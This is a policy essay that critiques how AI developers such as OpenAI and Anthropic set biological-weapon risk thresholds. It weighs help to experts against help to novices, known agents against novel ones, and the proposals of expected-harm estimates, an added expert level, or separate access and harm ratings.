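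The ranking also makes more sense because High requires safeguards before release and Critical requires them during development. Novices cannot use an unreleased model and are unlikely to be able to steal it, but an expert group with money and connections might. So it can be right to protect a model earlier because it helps experts invent new agents, even if helping novices would cause more deaths after release. The argument is weaker if thieves publish a stolen model, since novices could then use it too.

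A higher rating also doesn't have to mean that fewer people may use the model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in cybersecurity but still released it to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra.

Novel agents also deserve special caution because governments cannot stockpile a vaccine against something nobody has seen. The worst outcome may therefore be much worse than average deaths indicate. Righetti's model gives this some support. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 with an AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and planning, and to 50,000 if AI also helps them find dangerous viruses.

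Finally, OpenAI considers more than the levels. In its governance document, it says it considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, and makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. A reviewer who saw that a model greatly helped experts with a deadly known agent could still take that into account.

### Where the defence falls short

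The defence works best for general models, since these tend to help experts first and novices soon afterwards. It does not work for a specialised tool that novices never become able to use. Such a tool could make experts much better at producing known agents for years without being classed as High. The defence also depends on the months between helping experts and helping novices being unimportant, although a model could be in wide use throughout them.

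The lack of defences against novel agents justifies ranking them above known ones only in some cases. OpenAI's example of a Critical threat is comparable in severity to the CDC's most dangerous known agents, so a novice who made one of those known agents would have something about as deadly. OpenAI would rate the model that helped her High, so the difference in rank must come entirely from the lack of defences against the new agent. That is a good reason for the higher rank when governments have a vaccine against the known agent and can distribute it in time, but a poor one when the known agent has no effective treatment.

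Righetti's figures can't be used to test OpenAI's ranking either. His highest estimate adds help with finding viruses to the coaching that already lets more graduates succeed, so it combines the effects of more people and more dangerous agents. That help could consist of collecting sensitive results that scientists have already published, which need not produce anything novel. His estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year for coaching alone and 3,000 to 984,000 with the help in finding viruses.

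*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* objects to treating capability as something a model either has or lacks. It points out that the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon carried out a successful biological attack decades before language models existed, and it proposes asking how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. On this view, helping experts who work with known agents clearly matters. A model that cuts an expert's project from two years to six months lowers that cost, even if the expert could have finished without it. OpenAI's "net new" test mentions cost, but neither of OpenAI's two levels does.

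Holistic judgement is a limited remedy because reviewers can only weigh evidence that someone has collected. Anterola and colleagues observe that many current tests focus on help to novices, which makes it hard to follow how models' usefulness to experts is changing. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6's High rating does not indicate how much more a virologist could do with the model than without it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in its policy, which relies on arguments for safety instead of fixed tests, and writes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. With a named threshold, a company must at least say whether a model has reached it, but a company that decides privately that help to experts is acceptable may never have to explain why.

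Despite these objections, OpenAI's two levels are sensible choices for a company that has only two. One covers wide access to known agents, and the other covers the invention of terrible new ones. But the levels are a poor guide to a model's total danger, and some High models may pose at least as much risk as a Critical one.

### Setting thresholds by expected harm

A developer could abandon the grid and set its threshold at a number of added deaths a year. It would estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting harm for each group of people and each kind of agent, then add up the results. The total would include every cell of the grid, as well as the people and agents that fall between cells, so the developer would not need to decide whether a graduate student is a novice or whether an altered virus is novel.

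The drawback is that assessors would have to estimate numbers that nobody can observe. In cybersecurity, they can check their estimates against a long record of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no such record, so assessors cannot test a model of biological risk against outcomes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers so often use uplift studies for these weapons because reliable estimates are lacking. Uplift is also difficult to measure. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set credible baselines.

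The number of attempts is probably the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Righetti's example is ricin, a known toxin. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The result also depends on who makes the estimate. When six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his model, their median for AI that coaches people was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with his 14,000. The two figures are close for such a difficult question, but a company with a threshold of 10,000 would have to act on his figure but not on theirs.

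Estimates of success can differ even more. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) calculates expected casualties from a small open model's answers about known biological and chemical agents. For one agent, it estimated a 1.18% chance of success, while two reviewers with doctorates estimated 16.5%, 14 times as high. For another agent, it estimated 568.17 casualties a year, but the method is not precise enough to justify two decimal places.

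Assessors could use words instead. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separately rates how likely attempts, success and severity are to rise, using terms such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", and adds a level of confidence. This better reflects how little anyone knows. But the ratings don't include the size of a rise, so they can't show whether a small rise in severity outweighs a large rise in attempts, and that comparison determined the order in the worked example.

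For these reasons, expected harm is better suited to checking a threshold than to replacing it. Before a developer decides that help to experts needs no threshold, it could calculate expected harm with several plausible sets of figures. If experts with known agents rank near the top in many of them, the developer should reconsider. This check would take a small panel a few weeks, whereas rating every model this way would mean repeating the calculation, and the arguments about it, before each release.

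### Adding a level for experts with known agents

OpenAI could instead add a level for the missing case, as Meta did with its outcome for highly skilled people and high-impact weapons. The new level would probably belong below Critical, and it could require vetted access without requiring OpenAI to stop development.

The main difficulty is where to set the level. If it covered any significant help to experts, most good models would reach it immediately. Anthropic had this problem with an earlier version of its upper threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the threshold's wording, taken at face value, already applied to "many models". A level that every model reaches gives no warning, so a useful one would have to be limited to agents that could cause severe harm and that most specialists cannot currently make, and it would need a stated minimum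 improvement.

Assessors would then need trials with experts, who are scarcer and more expensive than students, though each trial might need fewer participants. In the invented example above, a model raises an expert's chance of success from 24% to 54%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 160 in each group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 5% among novices. Trials with experts would lose this advantage if the experts' gain were small, or if the practice task were so easy that most of them succeeded without help. Assessors would also have to use harmless substitutes for the real agents, and the results might not apply to the real ones.

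A new level would also affect the intended users of biology models. OpenAI's access conditions for GPT-Rosalind-6 show what a suitable response could look like. Infobae reports that organisations must show a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use and control over who has access. A qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment. An expert level could make such conditions compulsory for models that OpenAI now restricts at its own discretion. This would burden independent researchers and small laboratories most, because they may struggle to prove that they qualify.

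The warning levels proposed after the Mythos 5 decision would do something similar for the range between Anthropic's two thresholds. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, before its threshold for automated AI research. It does not suggest this for biological and chemical weapons, although the need there is at least as great.

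### Separate scales for access and maximum harm

The most thorough fix would be to give each model two ratings, one for access and one for maximum harm. The access rating would record how little skill a person needs to make a dangerous agent with the model's help, with levels for an expert, a trained graduate, a novice and someone with no training. The harm rating would record how dangerous an agent the most capable users could make with it. A model that teaches well but produces no new ideas would score high on access and lower on harm, and a design tool that only specialists can operate would do the reverse.

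Help to experts with known agents would then be the lowest step on the access scale. A model that enabled novices to work with novel agents would score high on both scales instead of simply being classed as Critical. Nobody would have to decide whether a High model is more dangerous than a Critical one before recording what each can do.

Developers have begun to collect evidence in this form. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists in its contents four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, followed by four on prediction tasks closer to design and discovery. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added a test of whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, according to Turner. A separate evaluation measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Tests of troubleshooting are mainly evidence about access,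 and tests of prediction and discovery mainly about maximum harm.

But the evidence about maximum harm is still limited. The test of hypotheses used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few to place a model on a scale with several steps. A high score would also show scientific judgement, not the ability to design a weapon. Assessors would have to rate maximum harm largely by expert opinion, much as Anthropic does now for its upper threshold. They would also have to make two formal determinations for each model, with two sets of borderline cases.

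A developer that rated access and maximum harm separately would still need to compare dangers. It would have to decide which safeguards to apply to a model with high access and moderate harm, and whether they should be stricter than those for a model with low access and extreme harm. It could avoid ranking the two models by basing refusals and monitoring on the access rating, and vetting and stronger security on the harm rating. A model that scores high on both would still need more than both sets of safeguards combined, because each additional person who can use it might make the worst agent it can help design.
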